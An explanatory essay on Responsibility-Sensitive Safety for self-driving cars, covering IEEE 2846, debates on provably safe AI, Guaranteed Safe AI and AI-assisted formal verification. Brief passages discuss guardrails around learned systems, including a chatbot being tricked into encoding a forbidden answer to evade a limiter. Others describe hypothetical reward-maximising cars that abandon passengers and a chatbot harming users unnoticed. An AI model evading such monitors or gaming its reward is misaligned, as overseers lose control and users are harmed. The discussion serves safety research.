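In *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, Mattas, Albano and colleagues (2022) simulated four models and recorded which crashes each could prevent. Two came from the regulation, the third was RSS, and the fourth was their own Fuzzy Safety Model, which brakes gently at a distance and harder as the danger grows. For RSS they used a response time of 0.75 seconds and set both the follower's minimum braking and the leader's maximum braking to 6 m/s². At 25 m/s these values give a safe distance of 29 m, which is shorter than the 44 m in the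 earlier example even though the response time is longer.

In the main test, a slower car cut in from the next lane. Under the regulation's simplest rule, an automated car travelling at 60 km/h must avoid a car that cuts in at 10 km/h if the gap is more than about 21 m. The regulation's models react to emergencies, while RSS and the fuzzy model respond to earlier signs of danger. RSS and the fuzzy model therefore prevented crashes that the regulation's models did not when the other car started far ahead and drifted across slowly. RSS needed slightly less room than the fuzzy model because it braked at full strength.

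But RSS also crashed in some cases where none of the other models did. In these cases, a much slower car close ahead was drifting very gradually toward the ego vehicle's lane. If the ego vehicle had held its speed, it would have passed before the other car reached that lane. RSS made it brake, which kept it alongside the other car for longer, and they collided.

Mattas and colleagues then tested the models on drone recordings from six sites on German motorways, where some drivers had eased off several seconds before another car cut in. They concluded that the fuzzy model classified these real cases best, and it went into a proposal to amend the regulation. They were judging their own model, as Mobileye had done with its 37 crash scenarios. The recordings contained no crashes, and the researchers named the small sample as their main limitation.

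The regulation now contains two driver models. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (2025) compared them with human drivers. In near-crash cut-ins, one model generally responded later than the human drivers, while the other responded substantially earlier. Even a model written into a regulation may therefore be a poor guide to what a careful driver would do.

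### What IEEE 2846 requires

Mobileye and Intel also took the question of assumptions to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that publishes technical standards. Jack Weast, who worked for both companies, chaired the working group, with officers from Waymo and Uber. It had more than 25 member organisations, including car makers, suppliers, universities and governments. In *Metrics and Assumptions in Safety Assurance*, Weast gave two examples of assumptions the members had to agree on: the maximum braking that an automated car should assume of the car ahead, and the maximum speed it should assume of a hidden pedestrian.

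RSS was one of several models that members contributed. Another was Nvidia's Safety Force Field, which calculates the space each road user would need to brake to a halt and keeps the car from making those spaces overlap. The Rulebooks approach ranks driving rules by importance, so a car that cannot obey them all breaks the least important. Each of these methods needs assumptions about what other road users are likely to do.

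IEEE 2846-2022, published in April 2022, requires developers to consider a minimum set of assumptions about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users. An overview of the final draft by IEEE (2022) defines this as behaviour that is technically possible and has "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". The draft covered seven scenarios, and the overview gives examples of the limits developers must consider in each.

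| Scenario | Limits on other road users' behaviour |
|---|---|
| Driving behind somebody | Hardest braking |
| Driving between two others | For the one behind: greatest acceleration, least braking, longest response time |
| Driving beside somebody | Greatest sideways speed and acceleration, longest response time |
| A pedestrian or cyclist crossing | Greatest speed, fastest change of direction, longest response time |
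| Oncoming traffic | Greatest acceleration, least braking |
| A junction with a clear view | Hardest and least braking, fastest change of direction, longest response time |
| A junction with a blocked view | Hardest braking, greatest forward and sideways acceleration, fastest change of direction |

RSS clearly influenced the standard. The first two rows contain the same four quantities as the safe-distance formula, and a list of features common to the contributed models includes "proper responses". But the standard does not require developers to use RSS. That list is informative, meaning that developers need not follow it, and a safety model may be a set of equations, a set of general rules or a description of behaviour in particular scenarios. A companion paper from IEEE (2023) shows how several models use the assumptions.

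The draft also accounts for people who break the rules. Its crossing scenario includes pedestrians who walk against the signal, and its junction scenarios include drivers who run red lights. A developer therefore has to consider how fast such a pedestrian might move, even if the car would not be responsible for hitting them.

The tables in the draft use symbols instead of numbers. For example, the car ahead is assumed to brake no harder than some unspecified maximum. The working group did publish a review of 30 documents that reported measurements, but the values varied so widely that it would have been hard to agree on a figure. Pedestrians on a crosswalk averaged 1.5 m/s in one source, and the fastest jaywalker in another reached 4.6 m/s. The highest value in the review is 12.4 m/s, about the top speed of Usain Bolt. A pedestrian could technically run that fast, but a car that had to expect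 it could not get through a city.

The overview describes IEEE 2846 as the only standard that provides a framework for acceptable risk. That seems too strong, because the standard leaves developers to fill in the limits and sets no pass mark for any scenario. The scope published by the IEEE working group excludes errors of perception and prediction, so a developer could meet every requirement with a car that misjudges the distance to the vehicle ahead. The scope also states that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the overall system in all scenarios.

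### Who chooses the values

In April 2025, IEEE published guidance on the missing numbers in IEEE 3321-2024, a recommended practice for applying the standard. Developers first identify which scenarios and road users matter in the conditions where the car will drive. They decide which assumptions apply and update them as the situation develops. They then choose values or ranges and check them by examining how well the safety model meets their objectives.

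This gives developers a method but leaves much of the choice to them. A company that finds its car too hesitant can look for evidence to support a less demanding assumption, and two companies may choose different figures for the same road.

An amendment, IEEE 2846a-2025, adds more types of road user and scenarios such as lane changes. According to an IEEE status report, the approved draft was on sale in May 2026, and the working group expected to issue the formal version that summer. By then the group's officers came from Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company. Its eight voting members included Nvidia but neither Mobileye nor Intel. The US Department of Transportation and other regulators occasionally attended as observers.

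In January 2022, the working group knew of only two such assumptions for which regulators had set numbers. UN Regulation 157 classed any braking by the automated system above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre. Germany's rules for automated vehicles allowed a car to assume that vehicles in front would brake at no more than 10 m/s², which is the kind of limit Mobileye had asked for.

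## The model as a precedent for proving AI systems safe

Some researchers hope to prove that AI systems are safe, much as Mobileye did for its driving rules. Critics object that proofs work for software but not for machines that move through the physical world among people. David Manheim challenged this objection in a 2024 post, with RSS as his main example.

He argued only that proofs could be useful in one physical setting full of people, not that they could solve alignment, the general problem of getting AI systems to do what people actually want. He also conceded that engineers had already largely solved the problem he had picked. His argument has four premises.

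1. Programmers can verify the car's low-level software. They have already proved that some microkernels, the small cores of operating systems, cannot suffer certain common faults and will finish their tasks within a fixed time.
2. RSS defines safe behaviour. A car that obeys it and has correct information about its surroundings will not cause a crash.
3. Engineers can measure how often sensors fail, and can use redundancy to limit how often the car overlooks somebody.
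4. A simple, verified program can restrict a learned driver. The neural networks that drive are too poorly understood to verify, but the program can block any command that breaks the rules.

All of this depends on a model of the physical world. Manheim expects proof only that the car will not crash in a given situation if Newton's laws hold, not proof of the laws themselves. He also excludes sabotage, arguing that nobody blames a human driver for missing a stop sign that a vandal has removed.

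Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. The objections concern the other three.

### Having accidents and causing them

Manheim originally wrote that if everyone followed the rules, RSS cars would have accidents only when their sensors were wrong. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the post appeared, called this plainly false. He said the road might be more slippery than the car estimates, or the car might have to leave the marked road to get around an obstruction. In his view, RSS proves something about a greatly simplified world, and the whole question for provably safe AI is whether the result carries over to real roads.

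Manheim changed "have" to "cause" and added exceptions for pedestrians who jump out, other illegal acts, and events such as meteor strikes. He also argued that nobody should demand more, because if a system counted as safe only when no harm could occur around it, the only safe AI would be a dictator able to control every outcome.

That is a good reply to a demand for absolute safety, but it doesn't fully answer Habryka. A car that misjudges an icy road can hit a stationary vehicle whose driver did nothing wrong, and the car would seem to have caused that crash. So even the corrected claim needs assumptions about the road as well as about other people. Habryka also suspected that RSS would permit reckless driving near pedestrians if its assumptions about them were wrong. Manheim cited the 50 cm circle around a standing pedestrian, but that circle itself depends on an assumption about pedestrians.

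### Sensors that fail together

Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, objected to the third premise. A car can drive cautiously around objects it cannot identify reliably, but only if it detects that its identification is unreliable. Dietterich considers this problem solved for situations like those in the training data. To detect new kinds of object, the car needs an internal representation that distinguishes them from familiar ones, and he believes nobody can guarantee that it has one. Prediction has the same problem, because a car may encounter toddlers, kangaroos and newly invented vehicles. He concluded that safety in an open world cannot be proved.

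Manheim agreed with that in general but denied that it affected his narrower claim. He compared it to software security, where a proof that code has no exploitable bugs is worth having even though a fraudster can still trick an employee into revealing a password. Dietterich then suggested calling the field "provable safety modulo assumptions", where "modulo" means roughly "apart from", and measuring progress by how much researchers can reduce the assumptions. Manheim liked the phrase and added it to his post's title.

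The comparison with software seems weaker than Manheim suggests. Tricking an employee is a different kind of attack from exploiting a bug, so a proof about bugs can leave it out. But a car that fails to recognise a person and runs them over has caused the crash, which is what Manheim wants to rule out. His argument therefore needs a reliable limit on how often such recognition failures cause crashes.

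In their 2017 paper, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted at most one safety-critical sensing mistake per billion hours. Testing for this directly would mean recording the driving of 3.3 million cars for a year. They instead proposed building three sensing subsystems based on different technologies and combining their outputs by vote to decide whether a situation is dangerous. The vote can still result in a miss, where the car treats a dangerous situation as safe, or a ghost, where it treats a safe situation as dangerous and may brake hard in front of another driver for no reason.

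Let p be the highest probability per hour that any one subsystem produces a miss, and assume the same limit for ghosts. The vote produces a miss only if at least two subsystems do. If their errors are independent, the probability that a given pair both miss is at most p². Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow for some dependence by multiplying p² by a constant c. With three possible pairs and two kinds of error, the probability of a mistake is at most 6cp².

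If c is 1, reaching one mistake per billion hours requires each subsystem to make each kind of error no more than about once in 77,000 hours. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* therefore says that about 100,000 hours of recordings are enough if each subsystem is tested separately.

The saving depends on c being small. Suppose each subsystem misses a danger once in 100,000 hours, and for one pair, one in a hundred of those misses has a cause that affects both. That pair then fails together once in ten million hours, which is a hundred times the target rate. The chance of seeing at least one such joint failure in 100,000 hours of recordings is about 1%, and testing the subsystems separately would not reveal it. Confirming by testing alone that joint failures are rare enough would take something like the billion hours that the method was meant to avoid.

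So the case for independence has to come from engineering. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that radar works well in bad weather but can be confused by irrelevant metal objects, while cameras are impaired by bad weather but not confused by the metal. Fog and snow also impair lidar, which measures distance with laser light. But cameras tend to miss objects in such weather, while lidar tends to detect objects that aren't there, because particles in the air reflect its light, and the calculation counts misses and false detections separately. They add that a subsystem impaired by fog will report danger at high speed, so the car will slow down, and an unnecessary stop will then do less harm.

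This argument is persuasive for weather and metal, where the physics of the sensors differs, but less so for the problem Dietterich raised. If engineers train the software for all three subsystems on similar scenes, more than one may fail on an unfamiliar object, even though their sensors differ. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, a 2025 paper, raises a related problem. It lists the rarity of safety-critical events among the main obstacles to proving limits on the probability of failure, because developers must then rely on simulated data that may not match reality.

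### Limiting a learned driver

Another commenter doubted the fourth premise, arguing that a program that restricts a learned driver would either be too strict for the car to drive well or allow actions that nobody could prove safe.

Manheim replied that the RSS rules are simple enough to check. While a car stays in its lane, the program mostly has to limit the car's speed, and a short formula covers lane changes. The rule that the car must avoid any crash it can is much harder to check, but the guarantee that the car is not at fault does not depend on it.

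The 2017 paper already contained this design. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues let the planner use machine learning to judge manoeuvres, such as overtaking a particular car, and choose from about 10,000 options. RSS restricts the resulting commands and is meant to intervene only in extreme cases. The simulated cars in the Shanghai study also got through traffic under RSS, though cautiously. The commenter's dilemma therefore does not seem to hold for planning, provided the assumed limits are right. But the limiter gets the positions of other road users from the sensing system, and if that system fails to detect a cyclist, the limiter will not block a command to drive into them.

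Developers are now putting such limiters around language models. *DriveMCP* (2026) describes a driving assistant in which RSS checks constrain what the model may recommend and when it may intervene. The paper presents the checks as a transparent guardrail for a research prototype that does not replace certified braking and control systems.

*When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a review of AI agents for physical tasks, describes several similar systems for robots. One, SafeGate, rejects unsafe commands before the robot's program is written and uses an automated solver to check the program's safety conditions before it runs. According to the review, checks made without physical trials overstate how well programs work in the real world. The review also cites a study in which blocking software agents' unsafe actions sometimes stopped them from completing their tasks, the first half of the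 commenter's dilemma.

A limiter for text is harder still. One commenter noted that a chatbot can be tricked into giving a forbidden answer in code, so the limiter would have to understand every code the chatbot can use. Manheim agreed that no limiter could block every hidden channel if the output is unrestricted. He suggested rejecting anything unintelligible or not clearly safe, or requiring a proof with each output.

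### RSS and Guaranteed Safe AI

Manheim wrote his post to defend a research programme called Guaranteed Safe AI. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, named and defined the programme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They argue that tests alone cannot justify enough confidence in a highly capable system, and that developers should have to provide a quantitative guarantee. Such a guarantee has three parts, each with a rough equivalent in RSS.

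| Part | Definition | Nearest equivalent in RSS |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A mathematical description of how the system affects the world | The laws of motion, with assumed limits on acceleration, braking and response time |
| Safety specification | A mathematical description of which effects are acceptable | No crash for which the car is responsible |
| Verifier | A means of producing a checkable guarantee that the system meets the specification in that model | The proof by induction, with a check that the car obeys the rules |

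The two approaches are most alike in how they treat human behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of it that is both accurate and understandable. They suggest that the world model instead contain a set of possible behaviours, and that the verifier check the system against all of them. RSS does this for the driver ahead, who may brake in any way up to the assumed maximum.

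RSS differs from Guaranteed Safe AI in two important ways. The RSS proof concerns a set of rules, so a manufacturer still has to show that its own software follows them. The proof also gives no probability that its assumptions will hold, whereas Guaranteed Safe AI is supposed to account for uncertainty about the world model.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for how errors in a model weaken a proof based on it. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a result proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Mobileye's planner makes a decision every tenth of a second, or 36,000 an hour. If its model were wrong once in a million steps, the formula would guarantee only a 96.5% chance of an hour without a violation. To guarantee at most one violation per billion hours, the model could be wrong no more than once in 36 trillion steps.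 This is a worst case, since most wrong assumptions do not lead to a crash, but it shows how much the guarantee depends on the model's accuracy.

Manheim drew the link to RSS. Despite the similarities, Dalrymple and colleagues do not cite RSS, and their own example of a self-driving car uses the Rulebooks approach instead. They add monitors that check whether the assumptions still hold, and a backup system that takes over if they do not. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) cites their paper in its section on guaranteed safety, and *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) applies the framework's three parts to AI agents that use software tools.

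### Why driving suited a proof

Several features of driving made the RSS proof possible. The first is that few quantities matter, and the formula for the safe following distance uses only six. No such short list determines whether a chatbot's advice is safe. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that whether advice is harmful can depend on many kinds of facts about the world, and that people disagree about what counts as harm. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) notes that formal verification often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning, because these usually have no mathematical form.

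The rules also work on pairs of road users, so a car in heavy traffic can deal with each neighbour separately. Many of the harms people fear from AI cannot be checked one part at a time. For example, the answers to several harmless-looking requests may together give somebody the instructions for a weapon, and a check on each request alone would miss the danger.

Mobileye could also start from an existing norm, because courts and driving instructors had already worked out roughly what a careful driver does. Its researchers only had to turn this into formulas. Manheim thinks some other rules for AI could likewise follow existing law, such as laws that forbid people to help somebody carry out a biological attack. But he accepts that for dangers such as an AI system acting on its own, people would first have to define safe behaviour.

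Finally, a car can usually make itself safe by braking to a stop. The induction depends on this because it guarantees that the car always has an acceptable move. A software agent can stop even more easily, but stopping does not recall an email or restore a deleted file, so a limiter for such an agent has to act before the damage is done.

Designers can create some of these features where they are missing. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, an agent can act only through a fixed set of tools, and a program checks a proof before each operation runs. The contract covers only the quantities that matter, such as a sum of money, and nobody needs to model how the agent reasons. The guarantee still holds only if the description includes every relevant change, including those from outside. That is easier to achieve in a closed software system than on a street, so some AI agents may suit this kind of proof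 better than cars do.

### Whether writing proofs is still the obstacle

When Manheim published his post, proving things about real software was slow and expensive. In *Prediction: AI will make formal verification go mainstream*, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) predicted that language models would change this. He argued that they are well suited to writing proofs because a small, trustworthy program rejects any wrong proof, so their mistakes do no harm. The hard part would then be stating correctly what the software should do.

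Much of this has since happened. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reported that its model Claude, working largely on its own, had written the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines, compared with the 700 that Crisafulli and colleagues needed for the RSS result on a single lane. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries, the kind of work that had historically taken experts years. Claude also found long-undetected bugs in the process.

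These proofs have assumptions too. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they cover particular entry points to the libraries, inputs smaller than 64 megabytes, and a model of one type of processor and operating system. Within those limits, the programs will exit normally. But engineers can describe exactly what the processor should do because they designed it, and nobody can describe a pedestrian's behavior that precisely.

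Writing proofs is therefore probably no longer the main obstacle for RSS. AI could plausibly finish the cases that Crisafulli and colleagues left open, such as curved lanes and crossings, and prove that a car's limiter implements the rules. It could not prove that the driver ahead will never brake harder than 8 m/s², or that the car has detected everyone on the road. Those are facts about the world that somebody has to measure or assume. Checking that a formal model describes the world correctly is harder than checking a proof. *When the World Is the Test Suite* cites a 2025 case study in which GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model that year, usually wrote formal models with correct syntax, but the study did not settle whether their meaning was correct.

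### The RSS authors on AI alignment

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, who created RSS, also wrote about alignment in *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* (2020). They consider a system that learns by trial and error to maximise a reward, and imagine a fleet of self-driving cars rewarded for avoiding accidents, driving smoothly and keeping close to the speed limit. One day all the cars stop, and when the passengers get out, the cars lock their doors and drive off empty at exactly the speed limit. They do this because the designers forgot to specify that the cars should carry people.

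The paper first describes what it presents as the usual definition of alignment, under which a reward is aligned if every system that maximises it leads only to outcomes that people would accept. The paper rejects this definition because it would make all technology unsafe. For example, self-driving cars that work perfectly could still put professional drivers out of work, which could lead to social unrest. The definition would count that as misalignment, although a technology without AI could have the same effect.

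They therefore distinguish two kinds of misalignment. Misalignment is "strategic" if the system changes the world harmfully while learning to maximise its reward, as the empty cars do. It is "agnostic" if the harm is a later side effect of using a system that was not learning to change the world. Their example is Netflix, whose recommendation system learned what viewers liked and only afterwards led to binge-watching. They think agnostic harms could be catastrophic but are not specific to AI.

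On this basis they prove that learning from a fixed set of data is never strategic. The proof is short, because a system that only predicts labels for existing examples cannot affect which examples it receives. They consider trial-and-error learning unsafe in the real world. It can be safe in a simulator, but only if a person watching a simulated sequence of events can tell whether the outcome is acceptable, which they call the human validator assumption.

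If the assumption holds, the person can check a system by watching a random sample of its behaviour. To be 95% confident that fewer than one sequence in a thousand is unacceptable, they must watch about 3,000 and find nothing wrong. For one in a billion, they must watch about three billion. Mobileye rejected proof by mileage in 2017 because of the same statistical problem. Watching the sample also can't reveal whether the system behaves differently outside the simulator, a danger that Dalrymple and colleagues raise about tests in general.

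The paper concedes that the assumption may fail. A chatbot rewarded for making people happy might gradually make them less intelligent, and someone reading its conversations might never notice. The paper calls this "the matrix problem", after the film, and says a reliable human validator will probably exist only in narrow applications.

The 2020 paper never mentions RSS, even though self-driving cars are one of its main examples. Both papers replace an impossible standard of safety with a narrower one that allows a proof, but they treat delayed harm differently. The 2017 paper adopts rules that exclude "butterfly effects" on the road. The 2020 paper uses the same term for harms that emerge after a system is released, and leaves those harms outside its definition of the problem.
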